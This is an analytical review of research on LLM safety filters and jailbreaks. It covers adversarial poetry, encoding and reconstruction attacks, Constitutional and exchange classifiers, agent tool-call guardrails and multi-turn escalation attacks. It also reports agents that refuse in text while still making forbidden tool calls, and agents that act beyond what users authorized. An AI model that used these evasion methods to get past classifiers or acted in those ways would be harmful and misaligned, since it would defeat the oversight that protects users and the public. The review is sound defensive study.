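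Detection rates for plain-text prompts vary widely between studies. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 99% of the unaltered harmful prompts in Bassani and Sanchez's test but only about 22% of the harmful public prompts that Young used. A filter's detection rate can fall by 60 points only if it starts at 60% or higher.

### Poetry

The filters in these tests were separate from the main model. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested the main models, using their developers' default safety settings. The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems escaping control, each ending with an explicit instruction. They sent every poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers, and had three language models vote on whether each answer was unsafe.

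The models gave unsafe answers to the 20 requests in verse 62% of the time, with rates from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper gives no results for the same requests in prose, so it is unclear how much of the 62% is due to the verse.

The second experiment is better evidence. The team had one model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 prompts from a public safety benchmark into verse, using five of the handmade poems as style examples. The share of unsafe answers across all 25 models rose from 8.1% for prose to 43.1% for verse.

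| Developer | Unsafe answers, prose | Unsafe answers, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

That is about a fivefold increase overall. The figure of "up to 18 times" in the abstract fits only Qwen3-Max, and the figure of "up to three times" in the introduction is too low for most of the models.

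"Universal" is too strong for these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers less than 10% of the time on average. Refusal training still covers some styles better than others, but the size of the gap now differs greatly between developers, which is the main change since Wei and colleagues wrote in 2023. At least some of the gap therefore seems fixable. The experiment can't show whether the two companies trained on verse specifically or found a way to make refusals generalize.

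The models tested gave unsafe answers more often to the handmade poems than to the machine-written ones. Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe answers to seven of the 20 handmade poems, or 35%, compared with 5.5% of the machine-written set. The two sets cover different topics, so this doesn't prove that human poets make better attackers.

All three judges were also among the models tested, and DeepSeek-R1 was author, subject and judge. People checked 600 of the answers, and the paper reports strong agreement with the judges. However, an answer could count as unsafe just for going along with a harmful request, so the rates are weak evidence of how useful the answers were. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges tend to overcount unsafe answers, but they call their own rates a likely lower bound because they consider their grading conservative.

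The study also didn't separate the effects of metaphor, metre and narrative, any of which might explain the results. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) describes the results as consistent with Wei and colleagues' theory, since guardrails seem not to recognize harmful intent outside instructional prose. In a 2026 article in The Indian Express, Bisconti says that almost any change of style can work. An Anthropic spokesperson replies in the same article that bypassing one layer of protection doesn't bypass the others, which is a fair point because the study left out separate filters.

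### Decoding before classifying

An obvious defence is normalization, which undoes the disguise before the filter scores the text. A program corrects the spelling, replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters and decodes any encoding it recognizes. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that normalization could reduce some of the problems caused by typos.

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a filter that decodes Base64 before checking a prompt. It caught 7% of encoded harmful prompts without decoding and all 100 with it. It also caught all 60 prompts with meaningless suffixes. But it caught none of the 60 prompts that split a harmful request into parts and presented it as something innocent, such as research or teaching. Those prompts are already in plain English, so there is nothing to decode.

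Ahmed and colleagues say that lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60 missed prompts without flagging any of 2,000 harmless ones. Their own figures contradict this. They report that most of the missed prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is still below the lower threshold. They also report that the highest score for a harmless prompt was 0.027, but their precision figure implies that roughly 120 of the 2,000 scored above 0.25. The decoding result is more believable, partly because the team wrote the decoder for the same encoding it used in the test, so it could be expected to work.

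A decoder can handle only the encodings on its list. Veiled wording and verse are harder to normalize because no fixed rule turns a metaphor back into a plain request. Doing so takes a language model that understands the metaphor, and a filter with such a model would need normalization less.

Normalization can also damage harmless text. The rule printed in *Reflex-Guard* treats any four consecutive valid characters as possible Base64, so it matches ordinary words like "make". A sensible version would require a longer string that decodes into readable text, but even that could match encoded data that programmers paste into chatbots for good reasons. A spelling corrector could also change the name of an unusual medicine into a different one. Scoring both the original and the normalized text avoids losing information, but it can double the false positives. If each score wrongly flags 0.05% of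 harmless traffic, the pair could flag up to 0.1%, or 10,000 exchanges a day on the hypothetical service that handles 10 million.

Yang and colleagues propose looking for unfamiliar text instead of decoding it. Their filter measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of its ordinary training examples, and triggers an update when the distance is large. It flagged 95.5% of jailbreaks from outside that training data, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were such jailbreaks. But on live traffic, harmless text in a new file format or an unusual dialect might look just as unfamiliar, so someone would have to decide which prompts the filter should learn to block.

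Filtering the model's answers can also help, since an encoded question may still get an answer in plain English, unless the attacker has the model disguise the answer too.

### Would a stronger filter help?

Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter of equal ability could at least read whatever the main model can read. The evidence on whether a somewhat larger filter helps is mixed. In Bassani and Sanchez's results, the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 missed 20% of prompts with typos and the 1B version missed 44%, but they missed similar shares of prompts with veiled wording (32% and 34%). ShieldGemma's 9B and 2B versions also had similar results on veiled wording, and both missed every prompt in cipher. All of these filters are much smaller than leading chatbots, so the comparison doesn't really test Wei and colleagues' argument.

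*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested filters based on stronger models with a different kind of change, adding the sort of documents that a chatbot retrieves to help answer a question. The extra text reversed input filters' verdicts 10.9% of the time on average, usually from right to wrong. Filters based on OpenAI's open GPT-oss models were more stable than the Llama Guard family when checking prompts. But GPT-oss-20B was second most stable on prompts and least stable on answers, which suggests that a strong base model doesn't guarantee good coverage of every task.

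The poetry study gives slight support for stronger filters. DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to 17 of the 20 handmade poems, but it was also one of the judges whose combined verdicts agreed well with human ones. A model can apparently recognize harm in an answer it would have given itself. The judges had an easier job than an input filter, though, because they could see the answers.

Filters may also face a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that filters outside the main model face computational barriers to screening both prompts and answers, and concludes that judgement can't be separated from intelligence. This rules out certain guarantees, but a good filter could still catch most of the attacks people actually use.

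Linear probes might remove the need to run a second strong model. If the main model has decoded a request, its activations may represent the request's meaning, which the probe can use. The probe would still have to recognize harm in a form missing from its training data, and the probes in the previous section often failed at that even in plain English.

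## Filters that see only part of an exchange

An input classifier checks only the prompt, and an output classifier checks only the answer. Both will miss some attacks, even if they can read any disguised text, because an attacker can arrange the conversation so that neither part looks harmful on its own.

Input classifiers have trouble with prompts that become harmful only when the model processes them. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, benign text and leaves the model to assemble them. Each piece is harmless on its own, and the complete request appears nowhere in the prompt.

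Output classifiers have trouble with answers whose meaning depends on the prompt. If the prompt sets up a code in which ordinary words stand for dangerous ones, the answer may look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. This is one form of output obfuscation, but some forms don't depend on the prompt. For example, a filter could decode a Base64 answer by itself. Attackers can also hide both the question from the input filter and the answer from the output filter.

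### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to deal with both weaknesses. The first version, which Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025, paired an input classifier with an output classifier. The "constitution" is a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. For example, its rules on chemical weapons class buying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

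The team turned these rules into training data in several steps:

1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The team translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples to make them more varied.
4. A model that had descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote new attacks.
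5. The team added a pool of harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms.

When a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new data. Many of the harmful and harmless examples also come from the same process, so the filter should be less likely to learn the shortcuts that arise when each label has its own source.

Sharma and colleagues knew that an output classifier couldn't decode responses written in a private code, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set one up. This made the input classifier responsible for preventing some of the outputs that the output classifier was meant to catch.

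On the red-teaming sample, most of the improvement came from the input classifier. It cut the attack success rate to 2% per attempt on its own and to 0.5% when paired with the output classifier. The later version for chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

However, the human testing and the low refusal rate come from different versions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and none found a universal jailbreak. The later version, which had the low refusal rate, underwent only automated tests.

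### Scoring the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the paired design for their January 2026 paper, and red-teamers got past it with both kinds of attack. Their first remedy was an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does, and then keeps scoring the answer as it is generated, along with the conversation so far. When a request has been split into scattered pieces, the model often reassembles them in its answer, where the classifier can detect them. The classifier also has the prompt that defined the code if the answer uses one.

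The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team used its ordinary input classifier and gave it more text.

To compare designs, the team paid outside red-teamers to look for attacks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table shows the four designs in the order the team built them.

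| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Queries per vulnerability | Computation, compared with the first row | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | about 53,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | about 113,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | about 114,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
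| Cascade with linear probe | 1 | 198,000 | about 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers found vulnerabilities about half as often in the exchange classifier as in the old design, although two finds are too few for a precise comparison. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail level, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

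Access to the prompt may not account for the whole improvement. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, so a stronger model was scoring the answers. The two designs also protected different Claude models, but the team doesn't think this made much difference.

### The cascade and the probe

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a model about a third of the size in front of a newer exchange classifier. The small model scores all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Its threshold can be low because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

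The second stage never receives the exchanges that the first stage misses, so it can't catch them. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. The team tried to limit this loss by choosing a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of its known attacks, but a new kind of attack might score below that threshold.

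The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The newer second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold saving, and everything else accounted for a further factor of about 1.8.

In the final design, a linear probe replaces the small first-stage model. At each token of the answer, the probe calculates a score from the activations of every layer of the main model, joined into one long list. Those activations depend on all earlier text, including the prompt, so the probe has access to context that an output classifier lacks.

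Because each training label covers a whole exchange, ordinary training would teach the probe to treat the harmless opening of a harmful answer as suspicious. The team's solution was to weight each token's contribution to the training error:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's smoothed logit at token *t*, and $\tau$, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. If three points in an answer have logits of −3, −1 and 4, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. The penalty for scoring the opening as harmless is then almost zero if the exchange is harmful, while nearly the whole penalty falls on the false alarm at the third point if it is harmless. This weighting suits a system in which a single flag can cut off an answer.

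The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, fewer than with the small classifier and nearly as few as with the larger one. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with those of the external classifiers, so it could catch some attacks they missed. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well.

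The final system uses this combination for whatever the probe escalates. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The system's 0.05% refusal rate was slightly higher than the rates of the previous two designs.

### What disguise costs the attacker

Like ciphers and veiled wording, these attacks can make the main model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the plain-text questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the answer.

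The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

Losses like these matter more when a task has many steps. In a hypothetical ten-step process where each step depends on one independent answer, 74.2% accuracy gives about a 5% chance of getting all ten right, and 49% accuracy gives about a 0.08% chance. Real attackers can ask again or compare answers, so this calculation overstates the protection.

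The difference between the two attacks is less reassuring. One disguise preserved much more of the model's ability than the other, so attackers can probably find others that preserve even more, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also used only one model, and a more capable one might lose less ability because it could reassemble the question more easily.

### How far exchange classifiers protect

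A universal jailbreak may exist even if a bounty programme doesn't find one. No participant in the programme found one for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside it did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's later success against Anthropic's classifiers is another reason for caution.

Anthropic also ran the tests of its own system, and it changed the programme between designs. For the last two designs, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the later results more impressive. But Anthropic also stopped counting queries against participants' credits. This change may have encouraged more casual attempts, which would lower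 the number of vulnerabilities per query without making the system safer.

An exchange classifier still has to recognize the harm in the text it receives, and it may fail to connect the pieces of a scattered request even when it has them all. It also receives only one conversation at a time, so if someone asks for each piece in a separate conversation, or from another company's model, no single filter receives the whole request. Reviewing an account's history can connect some of those conversations, but only within one company.

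### Agents have more places to check

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search the web, edit files or run commands. In each tool call, the model sends parameters to the tool and uses the result to choose its next step. One request can lead to dozens of calls before the user gets an answer. A filter that receives only the request and the final answer misses everything in between, including any hostile instructions on a web page the agent reads.

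Software companies now offer filters for these intermediate steps, but developers often have to turn them on or add them. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that the company's standard guardrails check the model's prompts and responses but not tool parameters, and that outside data can influence the agent before the guardrails evaluate it. AWS recommends also checking incoming data, each tool call and each tool result.

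Microsoft lets developers check an agent at four points, but its documentation lists the two that cover tool calls and tool results as preview features. A guardrail set on an agent entirely replaces the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, a developer applies a violence filter to an agent's prompts and final answers but not to its tools, so nothing scans the tool calls and results for violence. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* warns that a hosted agent runs without a content safety guardrail if the developer omits the relevant setting.

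OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that when several agents pass work to one another, input checks cover only the first agent and output checks cover only the last. Developers can attach checks to individual tools, but according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to its software kit for agents, these don't cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files. Input checks also run alongside the agent by default, so even a filter that detects every harmful request in a test may block some of them only after a tool has acted.

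These documents describe what each company's software does under particular settings. They don't show how many products in use have the gaps.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's text does not always match its actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether models that refused a harmful request in text also avoided making the forbidden tool call. With prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79.3%). An output classifier that received only the text would have had only the refusals to evaluate in those 211 cases.

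The prompt made a large difference. With instructions that stressed safety, the equivalent rate for a Claude model was 1.0%. The 79.3% rate came from one model under unfavourable instructions, so it is not a typical rate for agents.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found the same mismatch with 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, a model with tools failed to refuse 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Linear probes trained on chat could therefore work less well if they rely on signals that fade when the model uses tools. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the models, so the weaker signal doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

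A filter that checked only tool calls would miss harmful answers that a model gives without calling a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gave seven models harmful requests and a tool for fetching web pages. Six of them made up a web address and called the tool on 16.2% to 58.1% of the requests. But models sometimes gave harmful answers from memory instead, and these added 11.2 percentage points to the average harm rate. A safety warning, a more restrictive tool description or both reduced harmful calls by 14.2 points on average. With both in place, the models still made the call for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

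### More context can make a filter worse

A filter that checks each tool call separately can miss harm that results from a combination of calls. Reading a file of passwords and uploading a file may each be part of a legitimate task, but doing one after the other could be theft. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, argues that filters should cover the full sequence of calls, parameters and results. Most guardrails in commercial use still check one call at a time, according to *AgentTrust* (2026). One obstacle is that a coding session can exceed 100,000 tokens, and a filter that rereads all of it before every step is slow and expensive.

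The extra text can also mislead the filter. Ready-made filters catch few indirect attacks even when they receive the hostile text. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that most guard models were good at spotting harmful tool calls requested by a malicious user, but much worse at spotting those caused by prompt injection. When the conversation history contained an injection, many guard models also flagged harmless calls as unsafe, perhaps because they were reacting to the hostile text instead of the call itself.

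Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the company deliberately withholds the agent's own messages and the tool results. Hostile text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve a dangerous action. A separate probe scans the tool results and adds a warning for the agent if it detects an injection.

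This design hides some useful information from the classifier. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search or invented it. But adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The classifier missed the fewest of these actions when the user's messages were removed along with the agent's messages and the tool results, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

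In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Most of the real misses that Anthropic examined had little to do with missing text. The classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. (Some actions never reach the classifier at all, such as edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later.)

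Some kinds of extra context help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or contains unsaved work. Anthropic made this its main change after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system with artificial test cases. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Facts that the software looks up for itself are probably safer to add than text written by the agent or a stranger.

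Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That is weak evidence for the filter, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. A similar automatic reviewer had a clearer effect in OpenAI's Codex, where it reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

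## How guardrails weaken over a conversation

Harm can also build up over many turns (a turn is one user message and the model's answer) without any single turn looking harmful. In a multi-turn attack, a user pursues a harmful goal through several messages that are each acceptable on their own. In context drift, the model applies its rules less strictly as the conversation gets longer, even though nobody is attacking it.

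The obvious remedies for multi-turn attacks and context drift conflict, though people often treat the two as one problem. A filter needs more of the earlier conversation to catch a multi-turn attack, while the model may need less of it to reduce drift. Starting a new conversation would probably reduce drift, but it also separates an attacker's next message from all the earlier ones.

### Why scoring each message separately fails

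Suppose questions about how toxic chemicals behave are five times as likely in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one, and a filter blocks when the evidence of harm reaches 1,000 to 1. One such question is weak evidence because students and safety officers ask it too, so the filter lets it through. If the filter scores each message separately, it will let the next 50 such questions through for the same reason.

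A filter that combined the evidence would multiply the ratios:

$$\frac{P(m_1 \mid \text{harmful})}{P(m_1 \mid \text{harmless})} \times \cdots \times \frac{P(m_n \mid \text{harmful})}{P(m_n \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Here $m_1$ to $m_n$ are the messages so far. Four messages give a product of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, which is still below the threshold. The fifth raises it to 3,125, which triggers a block.

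This calculation assumes that the messages are independent, which they rarely are. Someone who has asked one question about chemistry will probably ask another, whatever the reason. If each message after the first multiplies the evidence by only 2, the evidence doesn't pass 1,000 to 1 until the ninth message. A filter that wrongly assumed independence would still block at the fifth message, when the evidence was really only 80 to 1.

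Even with a likelihood ratio of 3,125 to 1 after five messages, the user probably doesn't mean harm, because harmful conversations are so rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a filter that blocked at the fifth message would be wrong about 32 times in 33. If the messages were independent, it would take eight for harm to become the more likely explanation.

*SafeDream* (2026) uses a more practical version of the same idea. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, which turns multiplication into addition, and keeps a running total:

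$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa)$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is the log-odds for turn *t*, and $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a set threshold. In the toy example, each message would add about 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5), and the threshold would be 6.91 (the natural logarithm of 1,000). The total would be 6.44 after four messages and would pass the threshold after five, at 8.05.

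Because the total can't fall below zero, an attacker can't open with 20 harmless messages to offset harmful ones later. But this floor also makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If a filter multiplies the ratios without a floor, and the ratios are correct, at most one harmless conversation in 1,000 will ever reach 1,000 to 1, however long it runs. If the total keeps restarting from zero, a chance run of odd messages will eventually set off the alarm in a harmless conversation.

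*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) lists five ways attackers can spread harm over a conversation. They can collect the parts of a forbidden procedure separately, gather harmless facts about a person that together identify them, or move the topic towards harm in small steps. They can also reframe a refused request until the model complies, or plant misleading rules that later answers rely on. A filter that only adds up suspicious messages could entirely miss an attempt to identify someone, because the individual questions may carry no evidence of harm.

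### What conversation-level scoring costs

Rescoring the whole conversation after every turn takes much more computation than scoring each turn separately. If each turn has 300 tokens, a filter that scores 20 turns separately processes 6,000 tokens, while one that starts from the beginning each time processes 63,000, or 10.5 times as many. After 100 turns, the ratio is about 50. Saving intermediate results avoids most of the repetition but uses memory for every open conversation. Linear probes have an advantage because they read the main model's activations, which already depend on the earlier text.

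Another option is to keep a short running summary of the conversation. Mishra and colleagues built a system that tracks how far the topic has moved from the user's opening purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. A simple weighted average of these signals had an AUC of only about 0.60. A small trained network reached 0.919 on human-written attacks, even though its training data was synthetic.

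Filters that received the full transcript varied widely on those attacks. A small Qwen3Guard model had an AUC of 0.997, while the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had 0.695. Both had scored close to 1.0 on synthetic conversations. The human-written test may be easier than it looks, because the attacks came from one collection and the harmless conversations from another. A filter could score well by picking up on other differences between the collections.

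Mishra and colleagues did avoid a cruder shortcut found in CoSafe, an older collection of multi-turn attacks. Every gradual attack in CoSafe has three user messages and every comparison example has one, so a program that only counted messages would have a perfect AUC.

False positives are a bigger obstacle than computation. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports a detector that caught 78.6% of unsafe conversations and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. Half the conversations in the test set were unsafe, and 93.5% of the flags were correct. If only one conversation in 1,000 were unsafe, about 1.4% of the flags would be correct. Error rates like these might be acceptable for choosing which conversations to check again, but not for blocking them.

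A filter that reads the whole conversation can still miss jailbreaks. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor checked the accumulated text after every turn in 6,000 conversations. It raised an alarm less often in the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak (12.1%) than in the rest (15.1%). The rest may include failed attacks, so some of those alarms may have been correct. The paper attributes the missed jailbreaks to role-play attacks, in which every turn is polite and the harm lies in the framing that the turns build together.

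The filter also has to act before the harmful answer arrives. *PsychoPass* (2026) cut off the later turns of multi-turn attacks and tested what a filter could still predict. A Llama Guard model that scored messages individually fell to chance. A simple classifier that used the wording and overall shape of the conversation had an AUC of about 0.65 after four turns, so it would rank a failed attack above a successful one in roughly a third of pairs. Telling these apart is harder than the usual task of separating attacks from ordinary conversations.

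### Cisco's tests of 15 models

In 2024, Microsoft researchers described a multi-turn attack called Crescendo, in which a conversation starts innocently and escalates in small steps. Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, now uses gradual escalation as one of several standard strategies in its tests.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also analysed 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The table gives the success rates for single prompts and multi-turn attacks. For the Nova models, the single-prompt rates come from adding the published differences to the multi-turn rates.

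| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
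| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The other six models, all from the Claude and GPT-5.4 families, had multi-turn rates between 12.2% and 16.2%.

Single-prompt results did not reliably predict multi-turn results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn attacks* (2026) incorrectly describes success rates as climbing "across every model". The rate fell by 26 to 35 points for all three Nova models.

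The Nova results suggest that the two columns differ in more than conversation length. Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates. The single prompts used techniques such as impersonation and paraphrase, while the multi-turn attacks used strategies such as role-play. Comparing models within a column is therefore more reliable than comparing the columns.

Turning on reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, cut the multi-turn attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5% in an otherwise identical test. This is only one model, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models safer in general. But a customer who turned reasoning off for this model, perhaps to save time or money, could roughly double the risk without knowing that the setting affected safety.

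Attack success depended much more on the model than on the attacker's strategy. Average success rates ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo to 29.9% for role-play, but within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79.5 percentage points. Individual models' rates also varied by strategy, so developers can't assume that a model with a low overall rate handles every strategy well.

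Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. They also relied on existing success labels without rechecking them, so the rates are weak evidence of how much usable help an attacker would get. Cisco has a commercial reason to publish alarming results, but it reported the Nova figures plainly, even though they don't fit its subtitle's claim that closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure. An earlier Cisco test covered eight models that anyone can download. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* gives multi-turn success rates from 25.86% for a small Google model to 92.78% for Mistral Large-2.

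In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on a Cisco test of whether chatbots would give out information about biological weapons. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes*, the researchers gradually steered the conversations to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, and obtained potentially dangerous answers. The article also reports that by 2024 OpenAI had found in its own tests that extended questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

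Constantin (2026) also reports, in the headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, that success rates reached 88%. This is probably not a success rate for questions about biological weapons, because it matches Grok's 88.3% in the May report, which covered many topics, and Grok isn't one of the three chatbots named in the biology test. The July result shows that each chatbot's guardrails could be bypassed, but not how often an attempt would work.

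### Long conversations or just more tries?

A multi-turn attack gives the attacker several chances to find wording that works. Five independent tries at Claude Opus 4.5's single-prompt success rate would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, close to its multi-turn rate of 11.2%. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 13%, well below the measured 24.7%. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differed and a second try at a difficult request may be no more likely to work than the first. But extra tries could plausibly explain much of the increase for Claude Opus 4.5 and only part of it for GPT-5.4.

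*MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn attacks with single adversarial prompts that had the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt of each. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and their success rate increased with the number of turns. Prompts that looked benign on their own became effective as part of a conversation. However, a six-turn conversation counted as one attempt, so the attacker had more opportunities to succeed than with a single prompt.

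*MT-JailBench* (2026) compared attack methods with and without a common limit of three retries per turn, ten interactions in total and no restarts. Some methods were much less successful under this limit, while Crescendo was comparatively stable. An attack's higher success rate in a published test may therefore be due only to the testers letting it run longer.

Earlier turns may weaken the model less than they appear to. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, about half of an attacker's messages were enough to recover the same progress in a new conversation. Some of the discarded messages may have helped the attacker work out what to ask without changing how the model would respond.

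The distinction affects which defence to choose. If most of the advantage comes from extra tries, a company could look for accounts that keep rephrasing refused requests. If it comes from accumulated context, the filter has to score that context. A fair test would compare ten messages in one conversation with ten messages with the same aim, each sent in a new conversation, and let the attacker learn from the answers in both cases.

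### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

Context drift can happen without an attacker, and some of the people it affects are in distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might respond to a first mention of suicide with a crisis hotline, but much later in the conversation give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

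OpenAI's statement about long conversations refers to recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, without naming anyone. It appeared while a wrongful-death lawsuit was in the news. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI's statement is general and doesn't establish what happened in Adam's conversations.

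OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, regardless of the conversation's length, and let through content the system should have blocked. The company was adjusting the classifiers' thresholds to fix this, but the classifiers are separate from the main model, so the change would not stop the model's own guardrails from weakening over a long conversation.

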